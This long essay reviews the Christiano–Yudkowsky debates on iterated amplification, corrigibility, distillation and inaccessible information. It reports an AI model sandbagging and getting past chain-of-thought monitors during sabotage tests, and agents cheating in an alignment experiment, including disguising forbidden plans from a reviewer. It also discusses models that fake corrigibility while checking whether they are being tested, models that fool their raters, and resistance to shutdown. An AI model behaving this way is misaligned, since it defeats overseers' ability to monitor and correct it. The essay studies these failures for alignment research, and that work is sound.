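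For amplification, this meant that the induction had to carry only corrigibility from one model to the next, rather than a perfect set of values, and small losses would repair themselves. Christiano described the essay as rambling and the argument as not at all formal. He gave perhaps 50–50 odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analysing AI systems. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* lists formalising corrigibility as one of the main open problems, and reports that he would be far more pessimistic about the agenda if corrigibility turned out not to be safely learnable or not robust.

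### The mind that believes 51 is prime

Yudkowsky agreed that corrigibility probably has a core simpler than the whole of human values. But he doubted that anyone could find it by training on human-labelled examples, because he considered deference an "anti-natural" shape for a mind.

To explain the word, Yudkowsky imagined a superintelligence that believes 51 is a prime number. It acts on this belief even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, never comes to doubt it or learns to work around it, and reasons well about everything else. But 51 is 3 times 17, so the mind will find evidence against its belief whenever it arranges 51 chairs in three equal rows. Yudkowsky thought such a mind was possible and even had a fairly simple description. But almost everything that makes a mind good at reasoning pushes it towards the truth about 51. He did not think a developer could produce this one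 by asking people what would follow if 51 were prime and training on their answers.

He thought deference was similar, because almost any detailed way of thinking leads a capable mind away from it. He asked the reader to imagine deferring to aliens who eat babies. A person of average intelligence might defer to them if they had trained her hard enough in childhood. If she became intelligent enough to model the aliens exactly and rewrite her own mind, he found it much harder to imagine her still deferring. Great respect for them would not be enough, because her own thoughts would still have consequences that respect does not cover.

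A later commenter noticed that this conflates two claims. Adults with settled values would surely refuse to obey such aliens, but people the aliens had raised from birth, with no other influence, might not. Christiano's proposal is closer to the second case because developers control all of a model's training.

Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky were asking different questions. He wanted to know whether one can combine agents into a stronger one without introducing new incorrigible optimization, which he called tricky. He also wanted to know how much larger a model has to be if it must behave corrigibly on every input as well as do its job. Yudkowsky seemed to be asking whether a model trained to be corrigible in one situation would remain so in a new one, which Christiano said he did not care about. When asked about this later, Christiano admitted that "don't care" was much too strong.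 He explained that his agenda did not rely on corrigibility carrying over to new situations by itself, since the overseer was supposed to check each new model again.

Christiano and MIRI's researchers also meant different things by "corrigibility". In *Corrigibility*, Christiano noted that others had often used the word for narrow behaviours such as respecting an off switch, while he used it "in the broadest possible sense". An AI that is corrigible in his sense switches off because its overseer wants it to. MIRI's researchers had wanted something closer to a safeguard within the AI that keeps it open to correction even if its other goals have gone wrong.

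Suppose a household robot's goal drifts, so that it now cares about keeping the kitchen spotless whatever the family wants. With MIRI's version of corrigibility, it would still let the family repair it. Christiano's version doesn't ensure this, because the robot accepted repairs only as long as it was trying to do what the family wanted, and it no longer is. Christiano acknowledged that learned corrigibility is not an adequate defence against a model that fails in unfamiliar conditions. He wrote that other forms of corrigibility might be, though he did not find them the most promising approach.

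So the example of 51 is a stronger objection to MIRI's version than to Christiano's. Being switched off interferes with nearly any plan, and a researcher sympathetic to Christiano later found it plausible that accepting shutdown is especially anti-natural. The same researcher also gave a counterexample: parents know far more than a small child, but they still stop what they are doing when the child cries in pain, because the child knows something they don't. A critic answered that parents often overrule children for their own good, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI would need even less information from us than parents need from children.

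Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, has since claimed a complete formal solution to the off-switch game, a simplified model of an AI that a person may want to turn off. The agent has five separate objectives in strict order of priority, including deference, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth and doing its task. If the proofs hold, someone can write down preferences that make an agent defer. Yudkowsky had allowed for that in 2018, but doubted whether training on examples would ever find such preferences.

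There is little evidence on that. One critic of the basin argument pointed out that developers could train away every lapse if they could measure corrigibility perfectly, but they cannot directly measure the motive behind an action. Max Harms believes such a basin exists, but he argued against Christiano that training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences will not automatically make it corrigible. He would make corrigibility the AI's only goal. In an interview with Wiblin, he said that essentially nobody had tested this idea and that there were no benchmarks or training runs for it.

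### Failing only when it counts

A commenter on the FAQ worried about a model that only seems corrigible. It would spend 99% of its thinking on doing what a corrigible agent would do, and 1% on working out whether it is still being tested. This behaviour might also have a broad basin around it.

Christiano agreed that such an agent is not in his basin, but thought the basin still helps because it turns a slow decay into a discrete event, which people can search for. If any input would make the model turn on its developers, their search must make them much more likely to find it in training than to encounter it afterwards. He wanted to give the searchers advantages that don't exist outside training. In February he had suggested altering the model's internal calculations and looking inside it. They could also search for something easier to find, such as any input that leads to a remotely suspicious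 thought.

Christiano did not prove that these advantages would suffice. But the commenter had concluded that only a complete understanding of the model's thinking could catch the hidden 1%, and Christiano was right that a vague intuition cannot support a claim about every possible method.

### Checking the reasoning one step at a time

Looking for suspicious thoughts assumes that an overseer can recognise them. Yudkowsky understood Christiano to be proposing that people, or models trained to act like teams of people, would inspect each step of an AI's reasoning and approve it if it looked intelligent, corrigible and aligned. He objected that this is the alignment problem itself, because anyone who can check individual steps for properties that reliably make the whole intelligent and aligned already knows enough to build an aligned intelligence from such steps.

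Christiano partly agreed. He thought that such a person would know how to build an aligned AI, but that the AI might be hopelessly inefficient, because she could know which ways of thinking are safe without knowing which ones work.

Yudkowsky also argued that a stream of words, however long, leaves out much of what makes a mind intelligent. Someone who can talk sensibly about Go but cannot learn from playing it is not a complete general intelligence. The inspector would therefore also have to approve steps like "play a lot of Go and develop an intuition for it", and it is no longer obvious what a person inspecting the AI's reasoning contributes. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* answers the Go example by proposing that an unlimited tree of people could search through all the possible moves. For translation, where speakers often cannot explain why a sentence sounds right, Zhu recalled Christiano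 saying that at some point one probably has to trust a statistical regularity without breaking it down further. This answer concedes a good part of the objection. Christiano later described a similar gap as inaccessible information.

Christiano thought Yudkowsky had misread him. The overseer would mainly judge the model's actions and test it in hypothetical situations, looking inside it to help. If the overseer shared weights with the model, as in his idea for informed oversight, it might be able to use the model's intuitions without anyone putting them into words. He hoped that if a model had learned how to cause a catastrophe, explaining how its action would do so would not be much harder than learning it had been. He expected Yudkowsky to doubt this, and said that it was complicated. But the misreading was understandable, because in 2017 Christiano had written that he hoped agents would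 learn to reason "by human supervision over reasoning steps" and pick up corrigibility along the way.

Current language models write out much of their reasoning before they act, and developers check this "chain of thought" for bad intentions. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, reported that this had become harder. Astra has more control than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, over what it writes in its chain of thought, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. In tests, it could do badly on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's monitors while carrying out sabotage. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card called the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

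These results come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI also found Astra better aligned than Sol overall, and saw no sign that Astra was hiding coded messages in innocent-looking text. The tests therefore show that a model can keep things out of its written reasoning when told to, which differs from having skills that nobody could write down.

Astra's design bears more directly on Yudkowsky's point. It uses looped transformers, in which a network passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, so more of the work can happen between one written word and the next. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were alarmed because other companies might copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all, and not necessarily because it made Astra itself harder to monitor. OpenAI concluded that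 developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. Yudkowsky and Christiano would both have agreed in 2018, since Yudkowsky never thought a model's written reasoning would be enough and Christiano already wanted the overseer to have access to the weights.

### Airplanes made of birds

Yudkowsky was also suspicious of recursion itself. He wrote that building an airplane takes enough understanding of aerodynamics, and that it wouldn't help to work out how to build birds, combine them into a platform that can lift more than one bird, and then combine those platforms into larger ones. He similarly doubted that a country would get rid of corrupt politicians if voters elected people slightly smarter than themselves, who elected people slightly smarter again, and so on to the top.

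He thought the first step of Christiano's recursion was already too hard. Gradient descent is a simple procedure with no aims, so developers can treat it as neutral. An AI that helps to train its successor is not neutral unless somebody has already aligned it. It would also have to be very intelligent, because a person with an IQ of 100 will not build an aligned person with an IQ of 140, even given a thousand years. The scheme would therefore need something smart and dangerous at the start, and only gradient descent would be available to align it.

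*Paul's research agenda FAQ* contains what amounts to an opposing argument, about mathematical ability. Suppose that someone with an IQ of 180 who knows only arithmetic could prove Fermat's last theorem in 2,000 years. Suppose also that someone 20 points lower always needs 100 years to make the progress that the more intelligent person makes in one. A person with an IQ of 120 could then prove the theorem in

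2,000 × 100 × 100 × 100 = 2,000,000,000 years.

The multiplication is correct, but the hundreds are guesses, and the argument fails if there is any 20-point gap that no amount of time can bridge. The argument also covers only ability, whereas Yudkowsky's example was about an AI builder's need to get the successor's motives right at every step.

Christiano "totally" agreed that any safe method of amplification could probably also produce a safe AI without the loop, using an enormous amount of computation, and called this a great reason to think amplification would be hard. He compared it to AlphaGo Zero, whose designers needed a search that would play perfect Go with infinite computing power, and *still* needed the loop to get a program that plays well on a real computer. The loop makes practical something that was already possible in principle. The bird example doesn't capture this, since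 a machine made of birds would cost more than an airplane. But if nobody knows how to combine the copies safely, there is no safe method for the loop to speed up. Christiano's best guess was that this accounted for half of their disagreement, and that the other half was whether anything like gradient descent can give a worst-case guarantee.

Yudkowsky also did not believe that a complicated recursive scheme would work on the first try, or even the tenth, after six extra months of work. Christiano said it would not have to, because people could first try it many times on small systems whose failures do no lasting harm. He compared Yudkowsky to someone who says that keeping messages secret from more powerful eavesdroppers will always take a lot of extra work. Christiano wanted to write something like a cryptographic library. Such a library takes time to get working, and more time to fix the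 problems that appear the first few times people scale it up. After that, when computers get faster, users choose a longer key and run the same program.

Christiano argued that there was a more than 1/3 chance that aligning AI is a task that scales well in this way, and he took Yudkowsky to be more than 90% confident that it isn't. Christiano's claim is therefore compatible with Yudkowsky probably being right. Christiano gave significant weight to a future in which alignment needs constant improvised repairs, and was interested in institutions that could support such work. He added that even if he were completely convinced on this point, he would be far from thinking that MIRI's public position was the right response.

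One can accept Christiano's view of corrigibility without accepting his recursive training loop. *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026) treats his hope for approval-directed agents and the loop that was supposed to produce them as separate foundations of his programme. Its author has always been sceptical of the loop.

### Wei Dai's third guarantee

Christiano still had to show how one model could be used to verify that the next was trustworthy. He wanted every model to do its tasks well on average (the performance guarantee) and never to engage in incorrigible optimization, whatever the input (the control guarantee).

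In the same comments, Wei Dai considered the current model, A, the team built from its copies, Amplify(A), and the next model, B. Dai asked why B should satisfy both guarantees if Amplify(A) does. Distillation might introduce some harmful optimization into B, and Amplify(A) has to notice it. But the performance guarantee covers only average work, so the team might miss an obscure case. The control guarantee ensures that the team does nothing harmful itself, not that it can find harm in B. Dai concluded that the induction needs a third guarantee. The team must be able to detect any violation of the control guarantee in B and in every later model, and any violation of this third guarantee as well.

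Christiano answered that detection is itself one of the team's tasks. Developers ask the team to find an input, if one exists, on which B would behave malignly. A team that does this well on average will find such an input with reasonably high probability, and its worst-case performance does not matter.

Dai pointed out that a team could be good at checking models on average and still fail on exactly one, which could be B. Christiano fixed this by changing what the average covers. The developers give the team the task of checking *the current model* so often that it makes up about half of the team's work, and a team that fails at it can no longer have a good average.

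He hoped this would turn good average performance into good worst-case performance. If the team fails in 10% of its attempts, then 10% of the tests are useless, but B does not necessarily misbehave on 10% of its inputs. Three independent tests would all miss a flaw only one time in a thousand. But as with majority votes, a blind spot that the whole team shares would affect every test.

Dai also asked what "on average" could mean while the models and their tasks keep changing. Christiano relied on a result from learning theory about regret, which measures how far a learner falls short of the best model in some comparison class. Over a long enough sequence of tasks,

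average performance of A > average performance of any model in the class − a small constant.

In the bound they discussed, total regret grows roughly with √(*k* *T* log *N*), where *T* is the number of tasks, *N* the number of models in the class and *k* a measure of how much the learner must try at random before it gets a useful signal. With a hundred times as many tasks, the average regret per task falls to a tenth. Dai feared that *N* would be astronomically large and make the bound useless, but the bound depends only on the logarithm of *N*, so a class of 2^1000 models contributes a factor of about 700 under the root. Christiano hoped to keep *k* small by having the team demonstrate good answers.

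The bound still permits long runs of failure. Dai noted that if total regret is 1,000 below the limit, the model could get the next 1,000 questions wrong without violating it. Christiano said one would then run the check 1,001 times, which would probably be a tiny part of all the training. That works in the laboratory, but Dai replied that tasks may change after deployment, and the remaining errors may arrive when AI systems think so fast that human feedback is far slower by comparison. Developers would then have to fall behind their competitors or continue without enough feedback. Christiano agreed that new errors could appear. He thought it more likely than not that, if amplification works at all, people could reduce the human's part to very small questions or remove it.

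Dai said he was finally starting to understand Christiano's thinking. But Christiano had only replaced the third guarantee with an assumption that finding a model's worst inputs is not too hard for a team built from the previous model. If that is false, Christiano said, "we are just screwed anyway". The induction therefore still depends on solving the problem of worst-case behaviour that he had told Yudkowsky about in May, and he said the overseer's part in it still had to be worked out.

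### When a weaker model trains a stronger one

A recent experiment tried something like one step of this induction. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents retrain other models to behave better. The project involved Anthropic, and the agents ran on its model Claude Opus 4.8. The agents worked on ten known failures, including deception, flattering users and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about half an hour and saw its scores on several public tests. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours.

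On all ten failures, the leading method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for two and a half years on average. The researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the researchers' best on all seven. But each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing how it did. The agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

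In these tests a strong model improved weaker ones, but in the experiment closest to Christiano's induction, a weaker model improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8, which had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 raised the early version's score on an automated audit of the ten failures to 65%. The version Anthropic released, after its full alignment training, scores 72%.

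Yudkowsky had said that a mind of ordinary intelligence could not align a much cleverer one, and this result is some evidence that a model can at least improve one slightly cleverer than itself. The gap was small, 156 points against 158 on an index of general capability. The early version had already had some training on alignment-relevant data, and people had chosen the failures and the audit. The audit supplied a score, so Sonnet 5 did not have to judge whether the stronger model was hiding anything, a judgment the weaker models have to make themselves in Christiano's induction.

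A monitor also found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer that had to approve it. None of the methods reported in the paper came from cheating, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The study covered only failures that existing tests can measure. It left out tasks that people find hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it knows.

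## How the two sides read language models in 2021 and 2022

In 2018, Christiano and Yudkowsky could only guess whether a machine would imitate people well enough to be useful before it was intelligent enough to be dangerous. By 2021, they could check their claims against some evidence from working language models. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, could write passable prose on almost any subject, and programmers had started using Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. The two men disagreed about how strong this evidence was.

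### The debate about speed

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano mainly debated whether AI would transform the world gradually or in one sudden jump. Christiano had argued in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* that the change would probably be gradual. Yudkowsky responded live to the essay on 14 September, the two then talked, and MIRI published the transcript in November.

The speed of progress matters to amplification because a team built from the previous model has to check each new one. If capability jumps between rounds, the overseers fall behind. Christiano had already relied on gradual progress in a 2017 Facebook exchange, which began with Yudkowsky's deliberately oversimplified account of their disagreement. In it, Christiano treats "learn this function" as a basic operation that machine learning performs faithfully, and wants to combine such operations into something aligned, while Yudkowsky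 thinks that whatever is inside the learned black box will kill you once the box is large enough.

Christiano called this mostly correct and agreed that an arbitrarily large black box would be deadly. But he said that before anyone builds an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can build one with an IQ of 199. He argued that gradient descent makes capability rise almost continuously, so developers only have to preserve alignment across many small steps instead of putting it into an extremely powerful system all at once.

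Buck Shlegeris, who later worked with Christiano on the puzzle experiments, guessed that Yudkowsky would reply that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very useful, but nobody is likely to have one. Shlegeris expected him to add that even the first step needs a learner so powerful that unaligned optimizers can form inside it, and that somebody who skips the chain of slightly smarter agents will build an AI with an IQ of 200 first.

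Christiano answered that the first step needs only a subhuman AI, similar to those that already existed. He said anyone who expected that step to fail should therefore "stick their neck out" and say what such systems could not do. Shlegeris, still guessing what Yudkowsky would say, replied that such systems would not help much with amplification until somebody added features such as attention, memory and hierarchical planning, and that those additions would introduce the dangerous optimizers. Christiano thought the most important kind of amplification was to "think longer", and that existing models could probably manage the easier job of splitting up a question.

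By 2021, Yudkowsky had moved a little towards the view that AI would progress gradually. In a chat in early September that MIRI later published, he said he had been very unpleasantly surprised by how simple a system could be and still generalise, and by how quickly such systems improved with more computing power. He now found it more plausible that AI could spend a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence. Christiano's small steps need such a period, but Yudkowsky was not sure the period would help anyone.

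### Horses, cars and the speedup step

Iterated amplification came up only briefly in that chat. An anonymous participant suggested making human inspectors smarter by giving them AI help with every task people already knew how to check, then repeating this at the next level. Yudkowsky said he had not seen a plausible explanation, for any particular design, of how thoughts that people can check add up to powerful results that they can't check but can still trust. For example, he did not see how people could decide, by looking at the numbers inside a network, whether to build the molecular machinery it had designed.

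The participant did not want to trust a superintelligence's arguments. They proposed doing the work as people would without AI, and speeding it up by automating steps that people could verify. Yudkowsky compared this to strapping mechanical aids to a horse instead of building a car. He expected somebody to end the world with stolen code that did things the easy way, while the participant's approach was still fifty years of ordinary research from being ready.

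Yudkowsky then objected to distillation. He argued that because gradient descent is imperfect, the fast model will sometimes answer differently from the slow process it copies, and he saw no clear prospect of a replacement for gradient descent. This is surely right, but Christiano had always expected distillation to lose something, and he wanted the amplified team to catch the dangerous losses. To defeat the proposal, Yudkowsky would have had to show that the team could not find them, and he did not argue this in the chat.

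Yudkowsky was still less critical of Christiano than of most of the field. He said Christiano was trying to have "real foundational ideas" and that "they're all wrong", but that something might go right with ten more people like him.

### GPT-5 against Living Zero

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who wrote a newsletter on the field, got a more detailed answer from Yudkowsky that November, in a conversation published as *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (Shah and Yudkowsky, 2022). Shah asked why a person working with one AI could not supervise another AI. He knew the plagiarism objection, that an AI may know things about its own work that its supervisors don't, but he thought further research could probably solve the problem.

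Yudkowsky wanted something concrete, so Shah described debate, a training method in which two copies of one model answer a question and then argue, and a human judge rewards whichever gave the better answer. The questions would start with mathematical proofs and simple facts, might later include whether a minimum wage is a good idea, and would end with what to do next to save the world. Yudkowsky asked what the judge should do once each AI has told her that the other's plan is murderous. Shah said that if the training generalised perfectly, there would be a large tree of arguments justifying the right plan in terms people could follow.

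Yudkowsky did not believe development would ever get that far. In the future he imagined, people "fiddled around with GPT-4 derivatives" and never got them to design interesting new things by writing out their reasoning, while another kind of system learned to design things and then ended the world. He called that system Living Zero, after MuZero, a DeepMind program that had mastered Go, chess and video games. He expected the world to end before plain transformers (the type of network behind GPT-3) trained on huge amounts of text could reason about engineering like a smart human. If he was wrong about that, he expected "Paul-style schemes to blow up on the distillation step, but first failures first".

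Yudkowsky's reason was that text records the results of thought and leaves out most of what made the thought possible. Children play with Lego, early hominids chipped flint, and mammals have long had to reason about space. Humans draw on all of this when they read a scientific paper. A network given only the paper would have to recover those deep patterns from the words, and Yudkowsky saw no series of small improvements that would let it do so. Shah thought it would get there eventually, though he agreed that a system confined to text was unlikely to be competitive.

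Yudkowsky did not think that success would make such a model safe. He argued that a network that predicts new science must contain something that does science, just as one that predicts text about multiplication must contain something that multiplies. People do science by setting goals and working towards them, so he asked what else the network could be doing. Soares, who joined the conversation, made a similar argument about Christiano's hope for a model that is corrigible at every step of its thinking. He accepted that somebody who had mastered the design of minds could build one, but he expected ordinary training on many kinds of task to favour thinking organised around a goal.

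Shah and Yudkowsky also discussed whether weaker AIs could help with alignment research. Shah suggested having them label the parts of a neural network in words, or search for inputs that make another model misbehave. Yudkowsky thought people who hoped for AI help tended to confuse three kinds of it. He thought an AI that could write a textbook on alignment would be powerful enough to kill us, while one that helped with literature reviews would be safe but too weak to matter. Shah's tools were a third kind. Yudkowsky had always expected people to try them, but did not expect them to be enough. He thought that with better transparency, researchers might discover that a system was planning to kill everyone, but they still wouldn't know how to build one that wasn't.

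Yudkowsky returns to the imagined textbook in *AGI Ruin*, his June 2022 list of reasons for pessimism. For decades, most neural networks used a complicated function, the sigmoid, until researchers discovered that a much simpler one, max(*x*, 0), worked far better. He expected alignment to have equally simple solutions, but thought nobody would know them at the first critical attempt.

### Christiano quotes the 2018 memo

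The most direct exchange about language models took place in 2022, in the comments on a post by Soares about why an AI's abilities may carry over to new situations when its alignment does not. Soares had complained about people who thought GPT-3 refuted MIRI because it gave decent answers to simple ethical questions. He said MIRI had always expected such answers and had never thought producing them was the hard part of alignment. He asked critics to find out what MIRI's researchers had predicted before claiming the results contradicted them.

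Christiano partly agreed, and said such claims often frustrated him too. But he thought Yudkowsky's writing easily gave the impression that understanding people would be a central difficulty. He also thought some of Yudkowsky's predictions had been wrong. He quoted the 2018 memo, where Yudkowsky had called it "a pretty huge ask" for an AI to imitate a human faithfully enough that the imitation would also be smart, be a good person, and remain a good person as part of an enormous bureaucracy of copies.

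Christiano wrote that progress in language modelling made this view look "much worse than it did in 2018". It seemed to him that inexact imitations of people would do useful work and broadly share human common sense about what one ought to do. He thought they would probably keep these properties in a bureaucracy, though he said this was not clear. He found it quite plausible that all this would happen well before any model imitated people merely as a means to some other end. He agreed that hidden side effects would become a giant concern once a model did that.

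He also quoted older comments in which Yudkowsky discussed an AI that describes the effects of its plans. Two plans might both rescue your grandmother from a burning house, but one might also destroy her music collection. An AI that doesn't know that music matters may not mention the loss, and one that lists every consequence will never finish. Christiano thought GPT-3 already understood enough about what people care about to pick out the consequences worth mentioning.

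Soares agreed about the grandmother. He took the example to show how hard it is to specify exactly what you want, and he expected AIs to learn a pretty good concept of what people want fairly easily. But even if developers could pick out that concept and have an AI pursue it, he did not think it would be good enough for that purpose. He thought the AI would more likely learn what people think they want than what they would want if they were more like the people they wish to be. Yudkowsky described a related problem that February, in a follow-up to the conversation with Shah. If people rate outcomes and a model learns exactly what produces their ratings, it also learns their mistakes, and it will learn that fooling the raters is one way to get a higher score.

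Soares did not think the 2018 view of imitation looked much worse yet. He thought some tasks were so demanding that only a dangerous mind could do them, and that success on easier tasks was not much evidence about these. He pointed out that a good image classifier still can't pick out a screenshot of the code for a friendly AI from all other images. Good behavior from a harmless model did not impress him either. He compared it to chimpanzees, which have plenty of children even though their more intelligent descendants need not care about spreading their genes.

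He guessed that the disagreement about bureaucracies was about whether a group can split up hard thinking, such as understanding a mathematical problem well enough to have an insight about it. Christiano's approach required many harmless reasoners to do this together without the group becoming dangerous. Soares still doubted that they could, and thought no one had seen much evidence either way.

This narrows the dispute considerably. In 2018, Yudkowsky had objected to both the individual copies and the team, but Soares focused mainly on the team, particularly on work that even the language models of 2022 could not do.

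### How much should one good result count?

Christiano was not satisfied, because his impression was that nothing would violate Soares's model "until the end of days". Suppose MIRI predicts that powerful AIs will make plans whose consequences they can't explain. Current AIs that could not explain their plans would be evidence for this prediction, so current AIs that mostly can explain them must be evidence against it. That evidence is weak only if MIRI was already confident that current AIs would be able to explain their plans.

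Soares accepted the logic but thought each improvement favoured Christiano only slightly. Soares's view allowed for a wide range of outcomes, including language models hitting a wall that day, while Christiano's more narrowly predicted the next small improvement. Soares said he therefore lost "a few Bayes points each day" to Christiano.

Small losses can add up. Suppose a reader starts out undecided, and each new improvement has an 80% chance on Christiano's view and a 75% chance on Soares's. One improvement multiplies the odds in Christiano's favour by 0.80/0.75, or about 1.07, which raises the reader's confidence in his view from 50% to 52%. Ten independent improvements raise it to 66%, and thirty raise it to 87%. But the improvements are not independent, since one discovery about how to train larger models may produce twenty of them. Soares could also reply that his doubts concern a level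 of ability that none of these improvements has reached, in which case they barely count against his view.

He did not think language models could fully automate programming or engineering, and said he would be surprised if tools like Copilot improved smoothly until they could program something as complex as Twitter by themselves.

### Was the 2018 claim about imitation wrong?

Yudkowsky's three properties have fared differently. He was wrong about the first, at least as a forecast of what would come before serious danger. GPT-3 did some useful work long before anyone could plausibly call a language model a superintelligence. Neither it nor its much smarter successors had to imitate a human perfectly to become as capable as they did.

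The second property is harder to judge. Current models can usually identify what a decent person would do, and they do it often enough for millions of people to use them. But another commenter in the 2022 thread warned that people don't always do what they say they ought to do, and that a model trained on human writing may learn both to condemn lying and to lie. The Claude agents that retrained other models in the 2026 alignment experiment occasionally cheated, and a few times they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer, which suggests they understood the rule.

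Christiano's optimism looks weakest on the third. In the 2026 experiments, teams of Claude models often behaved worse than single agents, and using a more capable model did not reliably help. Giving one member responsibility for safety mostly closed the gap, so Christiano may be right that a well-designed bureaucracy can preserve good behaviour, though this doesn't happen by default.

These models are also poor evidence about whether imitation alone is safe. Developers first train them to predict human text, which is a kind of imitation, and then use reinforcement learning to make them more helpful and more capable. In that second stage, developers score the models on results, which brings back the problem of the Rubik's Cube program with the hidden transmitter. Yudkowsky overestimated how hard it would be to get useful behaviour out of an inexact copy. But these models do not weaken his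 argument that inexact copying gives no guarantee against hidden harm, and Christiano never claimed that it gave one.

### Scoring the other predictions

Yudkowsky's forecast that text-trained models would never design anything interesting has done badly. By 2026, language models were writing out long chains of reasoning and solving research-level mathematics. In the alignment experiment, agents devised training methods that also worked on tests the agents had never seen. The strongest systems have also descended from GPT-3 and its relatives, not from a game-playing program.

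Yudkowsky had limited his forecast to "unelaborated" transformers, though, and he told Shah that it might no longer apply after relatively small changes to the architecture, even if the result was still called GPT-5. The looped layers of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are such a change, and reinforcement learning gives modern models practice that no text corpus contains. Yudkowsky could fairly say that developers have added part of Living Zero to GPT. He deserves some credit for seeing that the additions would matter, but he had expected the text-based line of models to lose.

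Shah was also too pessimistic about whether models that work mainly in text could compete. He was more accurate in guessing that researchers would find a way to let a model spend more computation on harder problems. Christiano had made a similar bet in 2017, when he picked thinking longer as the most important kind of amplification. Thinking longer turned out to work very well for capability, without requiring a large team of model copies.

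The first failure Yudkowsky predicted did not happen, so his second prediction, that distillation would break the scheme, now matters more. Nobody has tested it properly. The 2018 puzzle experiments distilled teams successfully, but the puzzles had known answers and the models were far too weak to hide anything.

Soares's marker is also still undecided, although models have come closer to meeting it. In the sepsis experiment, teams of models wrote whole programs without human help, and the alignment agents ran their own experiments for two days. Copilot could do far less in 2022, but these projects were much smaller than Twitter, and people chose the goals and supplied the tests. Soares did not say how much of this human input "fully automated" would allow.

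Other claims from these exchanges are too loose to score at all:

| Who made the claim | Claim | Why nobody can score it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A distilled model will in places be untrue to the slow process it copies | Some errors are certain, and he gave no rate or severity |
| Yudkowsky | An AI that does better alignment research is dangerous because the work itself is so powerful | He did not say how much better it has to be, so success on known, measurable failures may not count |
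| Soares | An AI will not fix bugs that depend on a whole system's subtle behaviour until it is close to doing the core work of programming | "Close" has no measure, and the two abilities may arrive together |
| Christiano | Good imitation will come well before models imitate people only as a means to something else | A model that behaves well for bad reasons looks the same from outside |

The participants knew this was a problem. Soares suggested that he and Christiano try to work out specific bets, but warned that in the past they had mostly read the same history in different ways. Shah offered Yudkowsky a bet on whether alignment researchers would become more pessimistic as they watched their ideas fail. He withdrew the offer when he realised that by failure Yudkowsky meant the end of the world, because the bet could not be paid out after that.

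The clearest forecast in the 2022 thread came from someone else, a commenter who predicted that methods based on chains of written thought would take AI at least to human level, and that the gains would come mainly from more computing power rather than from new insights by the AIs. The first part has held up well so far, though people still disagree about what counts as human level. The second is less certain because AI systems now help design their successors' training.

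## The limits Christiano found himself: inaccessible information and obfuscated arguments

Christiano had been looking for obstructions, limits that no amount of amplification can overcome, since he first proposed the method. He described several candidates in October 2016, seventeen months before Yudkowsky wrote his memo. By the end of 2020 he had developed one of them into a general argument, and he and Beth Barnes, a researcher who worked with him on debate, had come across another limit in experiments with people.

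### Obstructions in the original proposal

In one of the 2016 examples, a team has to write a very good textbook on general relativity, but each member lives for only one day and has never encountered calculus. No member may be able to understand the theory within her day, whatever she is shown, so the understanding has to be spread over many people. Together they must still produce individual sentences that explain the theory correctly. Christiano wrote that this "sounds like a hard problem".

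This problem is almost the same as the one in Yudkowsky's Hessian-free example. Yudkowsky was therefore raising a difficulty that Christiano had published himself, and they disagreed mainly about whether anyone could overcome it. Christiano thought that concepts slightly too complicated for any one member of a group were the most interesting obstruction to study, and that the usual ways of organising people did little about them.

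Another example concerned human values. A person may need years of reflection to work out what she wants, and a team that can only talk to people for a day at a time may never find out. Christiano did not think this mattered much, because an AI could do well enough by knowing a few simple facts, such as that people want nothing terrible to happen, want to stay in control of their machines, and don't want to fall behind their competitors. Once the AI had kept them safe and in control, it could learn the rest. At worst, it would have to be very cautious in the meantime or risk doing something terrible out of ignorance. A commenter worried that formally staying in control might not help, because computers think so much faster than people.

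The last example is artificial, but it is provably an obstruction. Suppose a person's brain contains a random rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to learn the answer for a string is to read the string to her, one bit per second. She can hear 86,400 bits in a day, so no team of copies of her who each work for a day can find the answer for a string of 86,401 bits. Asking more copies about shorter strings doesn't help, because the rule is random and the answers for short strings are unrelated to the answers for longer ones.

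Whether this matters depends on what the rule contains. If it is noise, any other noise would do as well. If it contains facts about the person's values, the team is in the situation Christiano had just called tolerable. But Christiano wrote that "we may actually be in trouble" if the rule helps to predict the world, because a system without it may lose to a system that has it.

Christiano also acknowledged that capability amplification might be a restatement of the whole alignment problem. Yudkowsky later said much the same about inspecting an AI's reasoning step by step.

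### What Alice says and what she thinks

In June 2020, Christiano described a realistic version of the troubling case, in which a model is very good at predicting what Alice will say next. Its developers can train it by comparing its predictions with what she says. To predict her well, the model may have built a detailed picture of her thoughts, but that doesn't guarantee that anyone can get a true answer by asking it what she is thinking. Christiano called facts like what Alice is thinking *inaccessible information*.

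He counted a fact as accessible if developers can reach it in either of two ways. They can check it directly using other accessible facts, even if they can do so only once during training. Or they can get it by transfer, when the simplest model that answers checkable questions correctly also answers this one correctly. For example, a model that predicts tomorrow's weather by simulating the atmosphere might predict next month's with the same simulation. The accessible facts are all those that developers can reach by using these two routes repeatedly, and all other facts are inaccessible.

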